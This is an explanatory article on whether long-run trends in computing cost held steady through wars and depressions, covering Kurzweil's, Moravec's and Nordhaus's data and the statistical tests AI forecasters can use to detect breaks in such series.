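# Do long-run computing cost trends survive shocks, and how should AI forecasters test that?

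## The claim that computing costs fall steadily through wars and depressions

Price-performance is the number of computations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, and its inverse is the cost of computing. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) found that this cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion between hand calculation in 1850 and the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus judged that no other good or service on record had fallen in cost by nearly as much.

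On an ordinary graph of such a series, everything before the last few years looks flat, so analysts use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount. Growth at a constant percentage each year then appears as a straight line, and a line that bends upward means the percentage growth rate is rising.

The log rate, which is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, measures the speed of the trend. Dividing 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the size of the log rate gives the halving time. In a hypothetical example, a certain amount of computing power costs $100 today and $3 ten years from now. The natural logarithm of 100/3 is about 3.5, so cost falls at a log rate of 0.35 a year and halves roughly every two years. Percentages are more awkward because the same trend is a 30% yearly fall in cost but a 42% yearly rise in price-performance,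 while the log rate is 0.35 for both, apart from the sign.

AI forecasters care about this trend because cheaper computing is one source of growth in training compute, the total number of operations used to train an AI model. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, showed in its November 2026 update that training compute for leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training had grown 3.5-fold a year. The remaining factor of about 1.4 a year has to come from getting more operations per dollar. In log terms, that is a little over a fifth of the growth, and higher spending accounts for the rest. But the gains compound, so if operations per dollar stayed flat for two years while spending kept growing at the same rate, training compute would end up at about half the level the trend implied.

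### The smooth curve and its rivals

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the century-long chart famous. It begins with the electromechanical equipment that tabulated the 1890 American census. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he described "a smooth progression for 110 years" and a trillionfold gain over a century, with no visible trace of the Great Depression, the world wars or the Cold War. In *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson told a Stanford audience that there seemed to be "absolutely no coupling to the economy". He granted that companies had come and gone, but said that depressions, recessions and world wars had had "no meaningful impact" on the trend.

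In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers and reported that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of writing. These doubling times correspond to annual log growth rates of 0.23, 0.35 and 0.69. Since the rate tripled within the century, his claim that progress was smooth must mean that the rate rose gradually, without sudden changes during crises.

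The essay also gives a formula for the curve, in which the base-10 logarithm of calculations per second per $1,000 equals 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11. Its slope implies a log rate of about 0.17 in 1900, 0.31 in 1950 and 0.57 in 2000. Because the only input is the calendar year, the curve would be smooth however irregular the underlying data were, so its smoothness is not evidence that costs fell steadily. That has to be judged from how the data points scatter around the curve, and 49 machines in a century is about one every two years.

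More recently, speaking to the radio programme Science Friday about a 2024 book, Kurzweil called the trend "a straight line on a logarithmic graph", which is a different hypothesis from an accelerating curve. He said it ran from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to 135 billion at the latest point, which averages about 0.44 natural-log units a year over some 85 years. Because the series starts in 1939, when most of the Depression was over, it cannot show whether the trend held through the Depression.

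The choice between the two shapes matters a good deal for forecasts. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, extended Kurzweil's chart to 2023 and projected it to 2030. The straight-line reading gave roughly a tenfold gain, and the accelerating one gave something like a thousandfold. The post warned that its figures were rough, and Kurzweil's own formula gives about 260-fold over those seven years. One commenter asked for a theoretical reason to fit a double exponential at all. Another, a former chip designer, pointed out that successive hundredfold gains had taken six years, then nine, then eleven, so the trend was slowing.

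Hans Moravec, a roboticist, drew a similar chart from 150 machines, but his description of it fits less well with an undisturbed path. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) put the gain at a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. The log rate therefore doubled, from about 0.17 to 0.35, and Moravec wrote that the pace quickened when electronic computers appeared during the war. The pace kept quickening in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), which gives a doubling time of two years from the 1950s through the 1970s, eighteen months in the 1980s and one year after that.

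Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. By his figures, the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s performed perhaps ten times better than a skilled clerk, whereas from 1945 onward performance improved at an average log rate of 0.45 a year. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), an earlier version of the paper, spread that tenfold gain over the whole century before the war, which works out at about 0.02 a year, or a halving of cost every thirty years.

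All three authors think that computing improved faster after 1940 than before it, but they disagree about how slow the earlier period was. If Moravec's thousandfold figure is right, improvement was already fast and its rate doubled in the 1940s. If Nordhaus's tenfold figure is right, improvement had been very slow and its rate rose about twentyfold, so a curve that bends gently through the decade describes it badly. Nordhaus warned that the estimates for machines before 1945 carry large errors, so the disagreement depends on the weakest data in the series.

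### What it would mean for a trend to survive

"No meaningful impact" could mean several things. Cost might be falling along a straight line on a logarithmic chart, at 0.35 a year, when a shock occurs. A shock is an event from outside the trend that might disturb it, such as a war, a depression or a supply shortage.

By the strictest standard, the claim holds only if cost keeps falling along the same line through wars and depressions, without a pause. A pause would appear on the chart as a flat step. If cost then resumes falling at its old rate of 0.35, the new line runs parallel to the old one and stays above it, which is called a level shift. If cost instead falls at a new rate, the two lines draw further apart every year, which is called a slope change. Both are structural breaks, meaning lasting changes in the parameters of the trend. Cost could also fall steeply after the pause until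 it rejoins its old path.

Statisticians call a series trend-stationary if it always returns to a fixed trend line. The usual alternative is a random walk with drift, which moves each year by an average step plus some noise, so disturbances have permanent effects. A forecaster who assumes computing costs are trend-stationary will expect progress to catch up with the trend after every setback, while one who assumes a random walk will project from the current cost.

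The table shows four invented cases. In three of them, the shock stops the fall in cost for two years. In the fourth, cost keeps falling during the shock and falls faster afterward.

| After the shock | Pause? | What lasts | Cost ten years later, as a multiple of the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost falls at 0.35 again | Yes | Level shift | 2.0 |
| Cost falls at 0.70 for two years, then at 0.35 | Yes | Nothing | 1.0 |
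| Cost falls at 0.25 | Yes | Slope change, plus the lost ground | 5.5 |
| Cost falls at 0.45 | No | Slope change | 0.37 |

A trend can pass one of these tests and fail another. The trend in the second row fails only the test for a pause. The trend in the last row never pauses, so it survived if the test is for visible disruption, but it broke if the test is whether the old line still predicts cost. Much of the disagreement about the 1940s seems to come from using different tests. Kurzweil and Jurvetson looked for a visible disruption and saw none, while Nordhaus asked whether one slope fits the data from both before and after the war.

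The chart's scale makes setbacks hard to see in any case. At a live event for Transcendent Man, a documentary about Kurzweil, the speaker explained that each step up the chart multiplied price-performance by a hundred thousand. A doubling covers only 6% of a step, so the level shift in the table's first row, which would leave every buyer paying twice the expected price indefinitely, could easily go unnoticed among the scattered points.

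Nor does a pause need a shock behind it. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, a log rate of 0.40. Yet growth was only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, and then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Anyone who had declared a break in mid-2024 would have mistaken the gap between two product generations for a new trend. (Three years of data are also too few to settle the long-run rate; Epoch AI's own 90% interval runs from 36% to 66%.)

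### Calendar time or accumulated production

Whether a depression ought to disturb computing costs depends on what makes them fall. One long-standing answer is the experience curve, or Wright's law, after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture: unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, write it as

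y = y₀ + ωx,

where y is the logarithm of cost, x is the logarithm of cumulative production and ω is a negative number that measures how strongly cost responds. Against this they set a pure time trend, which they call Moore's law. Here the logarithm of cost changes by an average amount μ each year, however much or little anyone produces.

In periods without major shocks, an experience curve and a time trend are almost impossible to tell apart. If cumulative production grows at a constant log rate r, the experience curve implies that cost changes by ωr every year, which is a time trend with μ = ωr. Lafond and colleagues tested both methods on 51 products and technologies. They found that cumulative production mostly grew fairly smoothly and exponentially, and that the two methods forecast about equally well.

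The experience curve and the time trend give different predictions when demand changes suddenly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cost falls by 30% per doubling of cumulative production and that cumulative production doubles every year, so cost falls at a log rate of 0.36 per year. Then, in a slump, a year's output adds only 20% to cumulative production, or about a quarter of a doubling. The experience curve predicts a fall of 0.09 for that year, while the time trend still predicts 0.36. War orders would have the opposite effect, adding doublings and bringing cost down early. Because cumulative production can never shrink, a collapse in orders can slow or stop the fall in cost under the experience curve, but it cannot make cost rise. A rise would need another cause, such as a shortage of parts.

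Evidence is mixed on whether costs fall because of production or simply with time. A correlation between production and cost does not prove that production lowers cost, since cheaper goods also sell better. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially, which supports the view that costs fall with time.

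The Second World War offers a cleaner test, because battlefield needs largely set the demand for weapons, and output rose and fell too abruptly to be mistaken for a steady time trend. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) assembled American records on ships, aircraft, vehicles and more than 500 other military products. Production of one vehicle, a Ford armoured car, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed per car kept falling more or less continuously. Across all the products, experience and the time trend each accounted for roughly half of the decline in cost.

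None of these products was a computer, and the response to experience varied widely among them, but an even split is a reasonable first guess when nothing better is available. In the hypothetical slump, it would mean a fall of about 0.23 for the year, which is slower than the trend but still well above zero.

Kurzweil's own model leans towards the experience curve. In his 2001 essay, computing power per dollar is proportional to accumulated knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power per dollar multiplied by spending on computation. The log rate of improvement is therefore proportional to spending. If spending halves for one year, that year's progress halves too, and if spending then returns to its old path, computing power per dollar stays permanently below the level it would have reached. This ties progress directly to the economy, so the model fits a curve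 that shows no effect from the Depression only if spending on calculating machines held up through the 1930s or the chart is too coarse to show the slowdown.

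## Choosing and checking the cost series

Whether a cost series can reveal a slowdown depends on choices made in compiling it: what counts as one computation, whose price to use, how to remove inflation, whether to keep every machine or only the best, and whether to include running costs. These choices barely change the overall trend over a century in which cost fell about a trillionfold. But a break test looks for much smaller effects. The two-year pause in the earlier example only doubled cost, and several of these choices can shift the data by more than that.

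### What counts as a computation

Two sensible measures can show different trends over the same years. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a review of four long-run datasets, cites Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's finding that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, while floating-point operations per second per dollar (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts, the usual measure in AI) took 7.7 years. Those are natural-log growth rates of 0.41 and 0.30 a year. A series that used instructions until 1980 and floating-point operations afterwards would show the annual rate dropping by 0.11 only because the measure changed.

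In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and ran into the same problem. They scored ordinary processors (CPUs) on several versions of a standard industry benchmark. Some versions time a single task, and others count how many tasks a chip finishes in a given time, which favours chips with many cores. They also added graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. Their rates are in base-10 logarithms, so the table multiplies them by 2.3 to convert them to the natural-log rates used here.

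| Yearly fall in the cost of computing | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs, many tasks at once, whole-number arithmetic | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CPUs, one task, floating-point arithmetic | 0.19 | −0.14 (cost rose) |
| CPUs, average of four benchmarks | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| GPUs (from 2006) | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| CPUs and GPUs combined, slow switch to GPUs | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| CPUs and GPUs combined, fast switch to GPUs | 0.21 | 0.19 |

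A test for a break in 2015 would find a collapse in the CPU average and almost nothing in the last row. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much computing GPUs did, so they assumed a share of 1% in 2006 and let it grow by either 10% or 30% a year. Because the two combined series use the same chips and prices, whether a combined series breaks depends only on that assumption.

Even benchmarks meant for the same kind of machine can give different growth rates. Nordhaus compared his index with WorldBench, a test of everyday office software, for 1992 to 2002 and found that performance per dollar grew at a log rate of 0.62 a year on one and 0.52 on the other. A slope change smaller than about 0.1 a year could therefore be due to the choice of benchmark.

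### Whose price

In a 2002 draft of his paper, Nordhaus listed each machine's price and speed, with notes on sources. Commercial calculators had catalogue prices, but many of the machines from 1938 to 1949 were one-offs, for which a construction budget is the only available substitute for a price. Some of these figures are little better than guesses. The figure for the Zuse Z1, a German mechanical computer of 1938, is what it cost to rebuild the machine around 1989. The figure for its successor, the Z3, leaves out labour because Konrad Zuse built it himself. For EDSAC, a Cambridge computer of 1949, the evidence is consistent with anything from £2,500 to a million dollars. The type of price data therefore changes in the same decade as the technology, and a break test cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

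Rental prices have a different weakness. They include the seller's margin, so a break in a rental series may reflect a change in competition. Coyle and Hampton found that the performance-adjusted price of cloud computing in Britain fell fastest around late 2013, when a new competitor entered the market.

It also matters whether the price is for a chip or a whole computer. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. Nordhaus calculated that excluding the disks, ports and other extras would raise the yearly fall in cost over four decades from 45% to 48%. Using whole-computer prices therefore biases the slope only slightly, but switching from computer prices to chip prices partway through a series adds a false drop of almost three-quarters.

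### Purchase price or running cost

Nordhaus counts both, using what economists call the user cost of capital, which is roughly what it would cost to rent the machine. In simplified form,

c = [P(r + δ)/H + w] / q,

where P is the purchase price in constant dollars, r is a real interest rate of 10% a year, δ is depreciation of 10% a year, H is 2,000 hours of use a year, w is the hourly operating cost and q is computing power. A $10,000 machine, for example, carries a capital charge of $1 an hour.

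Including running costs greatly changes the measured fall in computing costs for early machines. The Victor Model 110, an adding machine that sold for $100 in 1919, needed an operator for every sum, and capital made up 2% of its cost per computation. For ENIAC, the electronic computer that the American army acquired in 1946, capital made up 96%. By the figures in the 2002 draft, ENIAC's capital cost per computation was about half the Victor's, but its total cost per computation was 1/86 of the Victor's. Most of the gain came from needing far less human labour per computation, which a series of purchase prices would leave out.

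Clerks' rising wages also partly explain why Nordhaus's pre-war trend looks so flat. The draft gives the Marchant Model M of 1935 the same computing power as the Victor, but the Marchant's operating cost per computation was 58% higher than the Victor's in constant dollars, because wages had risen faster than prices.

The formula fixes the interest rate, the machine's life and its hours of use, but a war or a depression can change all three. If an office loses half its business and its calculators sit idle half the time, each computation costs more. If an army runs a computer for 6,000 hours a year instead of 2,000, the hourly capital charge falls by two-thirds. Fixing these values makes sense for testing whether the technology stopped improving, but the resulting series misses some of the change in what computing actually cost people during the shock.

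### Which deflator

Nordhaus removes inflation with the price index for GDP, which covers everything the economy produces. He also calculates cost relative to wages. By that measure, computing became 73 trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006, about ten times the gain relative to prices. Spread over 156 years, the extra factor of ten is 0.015 a year. That hardly matters after 1945, when cost was falling at more than 0.4 a year. But Nordhaus puts progress before the war at around 0.02 a year, so the choice between prices and wages can change the estimate by nearly as much as the progress itself.

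Adjusting for inflation can also create false breaks, because deflators move most during the shocks being tested. The conversions in the 2002 draft imply that the American price level fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933. An identical calculator at the same sticker price would therefore have become 35% more expensive in real terms, and the series would show a setback in the Depression. Between 1939 and 1948 the price level rose by about 70%, which would make an unchanged sticker price look like a 41% fall in cost. Forecasters should also run the test on unadjusted prices, and distrust any break that appears only after adjusting for inflation.

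### Every machine or only the record-setters

A frontier series keeps only machines that are better than every earlier one. The best-known example comes from data that Koh and Magee gathered in 2006. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues reanalysed those data in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011) and explained that a frontier series is appealing when records are incomplete, because a compiler needs to find only the best machines.

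The drawback is serious for a test of shocks, because cost in a frontier series can never rise. Suppose the best machine on sale in each of five years costs 100, 70, 95, 90 and 60 per unit of computing. The full series shows a jump after the second year. The frontier series keeps only 100, 70 and 60, so a line through those points shows the decline slowing but no jump.

Frontier series are also fragile, because one entry with a cost that is wrongly low will exclude every later machine until one is cheaper. Nagy and colleagues dropped a 2001 computer after Magee confirmed that its figures were wrong. Dividing price by addition speed for the machines in Nordhaus's 2002 draft shows how much can depend on one entry.

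| Machine | Year | Additions per second | Purchase price, 1996 dollars | Dollars per addition per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burroughs Model 9 | 1905 | 0.3 | 5,630 | 18,800 |
| Victor Model 110 | 1919 | 0.3 | 712 | 2,400 |
| IBM Type 601 | 1933 | 2.5 | 80,200 | 32,100 |
| Marchant Model M | 1935 | 0.3 | 3,740 | 12,500 |
| Bell Labs Model I | 1939 | 10 | 196,000 | 19,600 |
| Atanasoff-Berry Computer | 1942 | 30 | 58,800 | 2,000 |
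| Harvard Mark I | 1944 | 3.3 | 1,560,000 | 473,000 |
| ENIAC | 1946 | 5,000 | 3,300,000 | 660 |
| IBM 604 | 1948 | 2,000 | 171,000 | 86 |
| CDC 6600 | 1964 | 3,300,000 | 32,100,000 | 10 |

On this measure, the Victor sets a record in 1919 that no machine in the draft beats until 1942, so a frontier series would have no data for the Depression. The Victor's speed is a generic figure for its class of adding machine, not a measurement of that model. The 1942 record is no more certain, because one historical source lists the Atanasoff-Berry Computer at 30 additions a second and another lists it at two. Using the lower figure would extend the gap until ENIAC.

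Keeping every machine does not solve the problem, because the draft has only three entries between 1920 and 1932. All three use Moravec's figures unchanged, and two of them have identical prices and speeds. Nordhaus described Moravec's data as thinly documented and in places inaccurate. Total cost per computation falls by a factor of 31 from the last of the three, a Burroughs machine of 1929, to the IBM 601 of 1933. That fall reflects which machines are in the list, not faster progress during the worst years of the Depression. The 2007 paper has more early machines, but a forecaster who wants to know whether computing costs paused in the early 1930s would need a new source, such as year-by-year catalogue prices for the same types of calculator.

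### The change of measure in 1944

Nordhaus's 2007 series is still the most careful attempt to cover the whole period. It contains 253 devices, 32 of them from before 1940, and he considers the data reasonably reliable for only 12 of those 32. He sets the speed of manual calculation to one, which means adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying them in 80. That baseline rests partly on a 1909 book from Burroughs, a calculator maker, in which a clerk takes nine minutes to add a column of figures that the company's machine adds in a minute and a half.

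No single test covers both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus chains several together. Up to about 1944, the main measure is addition time. A formula from Moravec links additions to later measures:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8],

where word length is the number of binary digits the machine handles at once. From 1944 until the 1970s, Nordhaus also draws on a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966:

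power = 10⁶ × (word length − 7) × memory ÷ (calculation time + input-output time).

(The 2002 draft takes the square root of everything after 10⁶, so one version presumably contains a misprint.) For later machines he uses benchmark programs, which time a computer on a fixed set of tasks.

The worry is that the measure changes in the same year that Nordhaus's test gives as the most likely date of the break. Knight's data could not have covered the earlier period. Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), a blog post that reruns Knight's analysis, describes two datasets, one of 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and another of 63 from 1963 to 1967. In Nordhaus's 2002 draft, the first machines scored by averaging the Moravec and Knight formulas also date from 1944.

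A change of formula can create a false break in two ways. If the new formula gives the same machine a higher score, the series shows a level shift. If the new formula gives more weight to something that is improving quickly, the series shows a slope change. Memory is the most likely cause of a slope change. For a machine with 32-bit words, raising memory from 1,000 to 10,000 bits adds about 10% to its score on Moravec's formula. On Knight's formula, it multiplies the score by ten, or by about three if memory enters as a square root. Memory grew very quickly after the war, so a switch towards Knight's formula could steepen the trend even if machines calculated no faster.

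In the first of two checks, Nordhaus compared his index with plain addition speed for machines from 1900 to 1978 and found that the two grew at nearly the same rate. This check is the more useful one because addition means the same thing before and after 1944 and doesn't involve memory. In the 2002 draft, the difference is 1.4% a year. Even if all of that difference built up after 1944, it would add only about 0.03 a year to the later slope, far too little to explain a break of about 0.4.

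The second check is a direct timing test. A 1.7 GHz Dell computer did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60. Moravec's formula converts those times to 4.7 × 10¹¹ times the power of manual calculation, and the chained index gives the same machine 4.1 × 10¹¹. This is weaker evidence for the index than it looks, although the agreement is impressive after so many links. Speed alone accounts for a factor of only about 4.6 × 10¹⁰. The remaining factor of ten comes from the allowance for memory and word length in Moravec's formula, which is also part of the chain. More importantly, the test compares only the two ends of the series. If the index gave every pre-war calculator a tenth of its true power, the Dell's figures would still match just as closely, but the series would show too little progress before the war and too much after it.

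The 2002 draft allows a third check, because it applies Moravec's formula alone to some machines from before and after 1944. By that formula, total cost per computation falls by a factor of about 250 between the Burroughs Model 9 of 1905 and the IBM 604 of 1948, and by a factor of more than 90 between the Zuse Z3 of 1941 and the IBM 604. The addition-only figures in the table above show a similar pattern. Most machines from 1905 to 1939 cost between $12,000 and $32,000 per addition per second, with the Victor as the exception, while the IBM 604 cost $86.

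So the change of measure did not create the break. The checks establish that cost fell abruptly during the 1940s and kept falling afterwards, but they do not identify the year of the break. Whether cost had fallen by 1944 depends on which machines are in the sample, because the Harvard Mark I, which used electromechanical switches, was far more expensive per addition than a 1905 Burroughs. The checks also do not establish the slope before the war, which still rests on a dozen reasonably reliable devices.

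### How far the other datasets help

Three of the four long-run datasets that AI Impacts reviewed measure general computing speed, and all three show a tenfold gain every five to six years since the 1940s. Because they share data, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. Nordhaus's dataset and Muehlhauser and Rieber's extension of Koh and Magee's both rely heavily on Moravec, according to AI Impacts. Sandberg and Bostrom used a list compiled by John McCallum, which AI Impacts considers more independent, though Nordhaus also took figures for recent machines from McCallum. The fourth dataset, a table on Wikipedia, had only two entries before 1990 and a 2015 figure that AI Impacts could not confirm.

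The series disagree about the earlier period. The extended Koh and Magee series shows a gain of 2.4 orders of magnitude over 48 years, or about 0.12 per year in natural logs, while AI Impacts reads Nordhaus's 2001 figures as showing negative growth. Selection probably explains some of the gap, since a frontier series includes only record-setting machines and so cannot show costs rising.

AI Impacts also warned that the vertical scale of Nordhaus's 2001 chart was off by about seven orders of magnitude compared with other sources. Three years later, AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* (2018) repeated the warning and added that nobody there had had time to investigate. The 2002 draft suggests a harmless explanation, which is that Nordhaus was apparently pricing one second's use of a machine, while the other sources were pricing the machine itself. The draft includes a Dell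 that cost $998 in 1996 dollars and had 2,760 units of computing power, or 36 cents a unit, but lists its capital cost as one hundred-millionth of a dollar. These figures differ by a factor of 36 million, or about seven and a half orders of magnitude. Taking 20% of the purchase price as the yearly capital charge and dividing it by the 7.2 million seconds in 2,000 hours gives the same factor.

If that is right, the discrepancy shifts every machine's capital cost by the same factor and does not affect slopes or breaks within his series. But extending the series with ordinary purchase prices, without converting the units, would create a very large level shift at the join.

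The series closest to AI training is much shorter. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts Epoch AI's data on GPUs designed for machine learning or used to train models with more than a billion parameters. It divides each GPU's theoretical peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its purchase price in 2024 dollars. Our World in Data adjusts for inflation using US consumer prices because no suitable index of AI prices exists, and consumer prices at least show what else the money could have bought.

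This series avoids the old problem of changing measures, but its fixed measure has a drawback. AI training now typically uses lower-precision arithmetic, which is faster. If chip designers concentrate on that, the 32-bit series will show slower progress while training keeps getting cheaper. Coyle and Hampton relied on an Epoch AI analysis in which trends were similar across precisions, but a new generation of chips could change that. The series also leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings, so an energy shock would not appear in it. And because it plots chip models without weighting them by sales, it describes what was available rather than what people bought, which Epoch AI's sales-weighted series covers.

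### A checklist for accepting or rejecting a series

1. Find out which measure of computing the compiler used for each machine. If it changes near the suspected break, repeat the test with one measure throughout, and reject a break that disappears.
2. Count the machines with documented prices and speeds in the decade before the shock and the decade after it. If there are only a handful, the series cannot test that shock, however many machines it has elsewhere.
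3. Check that catalogue prices, construction budgets, rents, chips and whole computers do not replace one another at the date in question.
4. Repeat the test with unadjusted prices and with wages as the deflator.
5. Test both the full series and the frontier. In the frontier version, remove each record-setter in turn and see whether the answer changes.
6. Test purchase price and total cost separately, and ask whether the shock could have changed anything the cost formula treats as fixed.
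7. Before joining two series, find a machine that appears in both and use it to check the units. Treat series that share their underlying data as one source.

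## How to test a cost series for a break

A break test compares how well two lines fit the logarithm of cost over time: a single straight line, and a line that jumps or bends at some date. The broken line always fits at least as well because it has more free parameters, so a better fit is evidence of a break only if the improvement is larger than noise alone would usually produce. Most of the effort goes into estimating how much improvement noise could produce, which depends on how the forecaster chose the date and on whether disturbances fade or persist.

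### The broken-trend regression

Let y be the natural logarithm of cost in year t, and let T be the suspected date of the break. The regression is

y = a + bt + cD + dD(t − T) + u,

where D is 0 up to year T and 1 afterwards, and u is noise. The coefficient b is the log rate before the break, which is negative while cost falls. The level shift is c and the slope change is d. Kejriwal and Perron (2010), in *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend*, use this form and a simpler one without the level term.

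In one of the invented cases above, the trend falls at 0.35 a year, pauses for two years and then falls at 0.25. If the break is dated to the end of the pause, b is −0.35, c is 0.70 and d is 0.10, so cost ten years after the break is e^(0.70 + 0.10 × 10), or about 5.5, times what the old trend implies. The regression needs both c and d. Leaving out c forces the two lines to meet at T, so the regression treats part of the jump as a change of slope. If d is left out instead, it treats a gradually widening gap from the old trend as a one-off jump.

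### Fixed dates and searched dates

If the date is fixed in advance, the standard method is the one the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. The forecaster fits the line with and without c and d, adds up the squared errors in each case, and calculates

W = (n − 4)(S₀ − S₁)/S₁,

where n is the number of observations, S₀ is the sum for the unbroken line and S₁ the sum for the broken one. Suppose 40 yearly costs give S₀ = 10 and S₁ = 8. Then W = 36 × 2/8 = 9. With no break and independent noise, W exceeds 6 only about 5% of the time, so the test rejects the unbroken line.

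This reasoning fails if the date came from the data. A forecaster who looks at a chart, sees a bend in 1933 and then tests for a break in that year has already picked the year in which the noise looks most like a break. Dates from history books can have the same problem, since economists remember the oil shock of 1973 as a turning point partly because growth slowed afterwards.

In 1960, Richard Quandt proposed calculating the statistic at every allowable date and keeping the largest. Nobody had general cutoffs for that maximum until Andrews (1993) derived its distribution in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. The usual theory doesn't apply because the break date is a parameter that exists only if there is a break. When there is none, the search picks the date at which noise happens to make the statistic largest.

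The difference is large. In the corrected table that Andrews (2003) published, the 5% cutoff for two changing coefficients is 5.97 for one fixed date, 11.72 for a search over the middle 70% of the sample and 12.80 for the middle 90%. The W of 9 in the example is therefore convincing evidence of a break if the forecaster named the year beforehand, and unconvincing if a search found it. (At a fixed date, noise alone would push W past 11.72 only about once in 350 tries.)

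These cutoffs are only a rough guide for cost series. Hansen (2012) points out in *Structural Breaks* that Andrews assumes the distribution of the explanatory variables stays the same over time, and the calendar year doesn't meet that assumption. In *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function*, Vogelsang (1997) extended the method to regressions with a time trend, which need their own cutoffs.

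The search also leaves out break dates near both ends of the sample, where too few points remain to fit a second line. Leaving out the first 15% of Nordhaus's machines excludes 38 of them, including all those from before 1940, so the search can't find a break in the 1930s. Trimming by calendar year keeps the 1930s in the search, but any line for the years before them is then fitted to very few machines.

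A search also estimates the break date, and that estimate needs a margin of error. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews several ways to calculate that margin. Large breaks are easier to date than small ones. For small breaks, the standard intervals are too narrow, while the method with the most accurate coverage sometimes gives an interval as long as the whole sample.

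### Several breaks

A trend that slows in a depression and later returns to its old rate has two breaks. A test for a single break can easily miss this pattern, because there may be no single date where the slopes before and after differ much. A trend that pauses and then catches up has three breaks: from the normal rate to zero, from zero to a faster rate, and from the faster rate back to normal.

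Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the usual method for such cases. For a given number of breaks, it finds the dates that give the smallest total squared error. A series of 100 observations contains at most 5,050 different segments, so the computer calculates each segment's error once and then finds which segments, joined end to end, cover the series with the smallest total error. This is faster than checking every combination of dates separately, since there are 161,700 ways to place three dates among 100 observations.

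To decide how many breaks there are, Casini and Perron recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which takes the largest statistic across models with one break, two breaks and so on, usually up to five. If that test finds at least one break, the forecaster tests whether adding one more break to the current model improves the fit by more than chance would, and keeps adding breaks until it doesn't. Skipping the double maximum test often means stopping too early. Casini and Perron also cite a 2017 result by Yang that matters for cost series. Estimating the break dates one at a time works in many regressions but can give the wrong dates when the breaks are in a linear trend, so the forecaster has to estimate all the dates together.

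None of this helps with a very short disturbance. If each segment must contain at least 15% of the observations, a yearly series from 1900 to 2006 can't have a segment shorter than 16 years, and the worst of the Depression lasted about four. A forecaster can add a term that equals 1 from 1930 to 1933 and 0 otherwise, and test whether cost was above its trend in those years. That is a fixed-date test, so it is fair only if the forecaster chose the years without looking at the costs.

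### Whether disturbances fade

Everything so far takes the noise to be independent from year to year, or nearly so. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, set out two models of the logarithm of cost. In the trend-stationary model,

yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ,

and in the random walk with drift,

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ, which is the same as yₜ = y₀ + μt + (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ).

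Here μ is the average yearly change, and e and n are noise, which accumulates only in the random walk.

Many series could lie in between. Suppose each year's deviation from trend is α times the previous year's, plus a new random disturbance. At α = 0.8, half of a disturbance is gone after about three years. At 0.95, that takes more than thirteen years, and at 1, which is the random walk, the disturbance never fades. A series with α = 1 has a unit root, and a unit root test checks whether that value can be ruled out. With twenty years of data, a series with α = 0.95 looks almost the same as one with α = 1.

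The choice of model determines what counts as a break. Suppose a war doubles the cost of computing, and cost then falls at its old rate without ever making up the loss. If the model is a fixed trend line, this is a structural break, because ordinary disturbances fade and this one did not. In a random walk, all disturbances last, so it may just be a large one. Kejriwal and Perron note that, with random-walk noise, even unlimited data would not reliably reveal the number of pure level shifts of a given size. A slope change, by contrast, alters the average step, so its effect grows over time in either model.

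Persistent noise also makes slope changes harder to establish. Suppose a series has 40 yearly costs and a possible slope change after 20 years. If the noise is independent scatter around a line with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between the two fitted slopes has a standard error of 0.011. If the noise is instead a random walk whose yearly steps have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.063. A slope change of 0.05 would be more than four standard errors in the first case, which is strong evidence of a break, but less than one in the second, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

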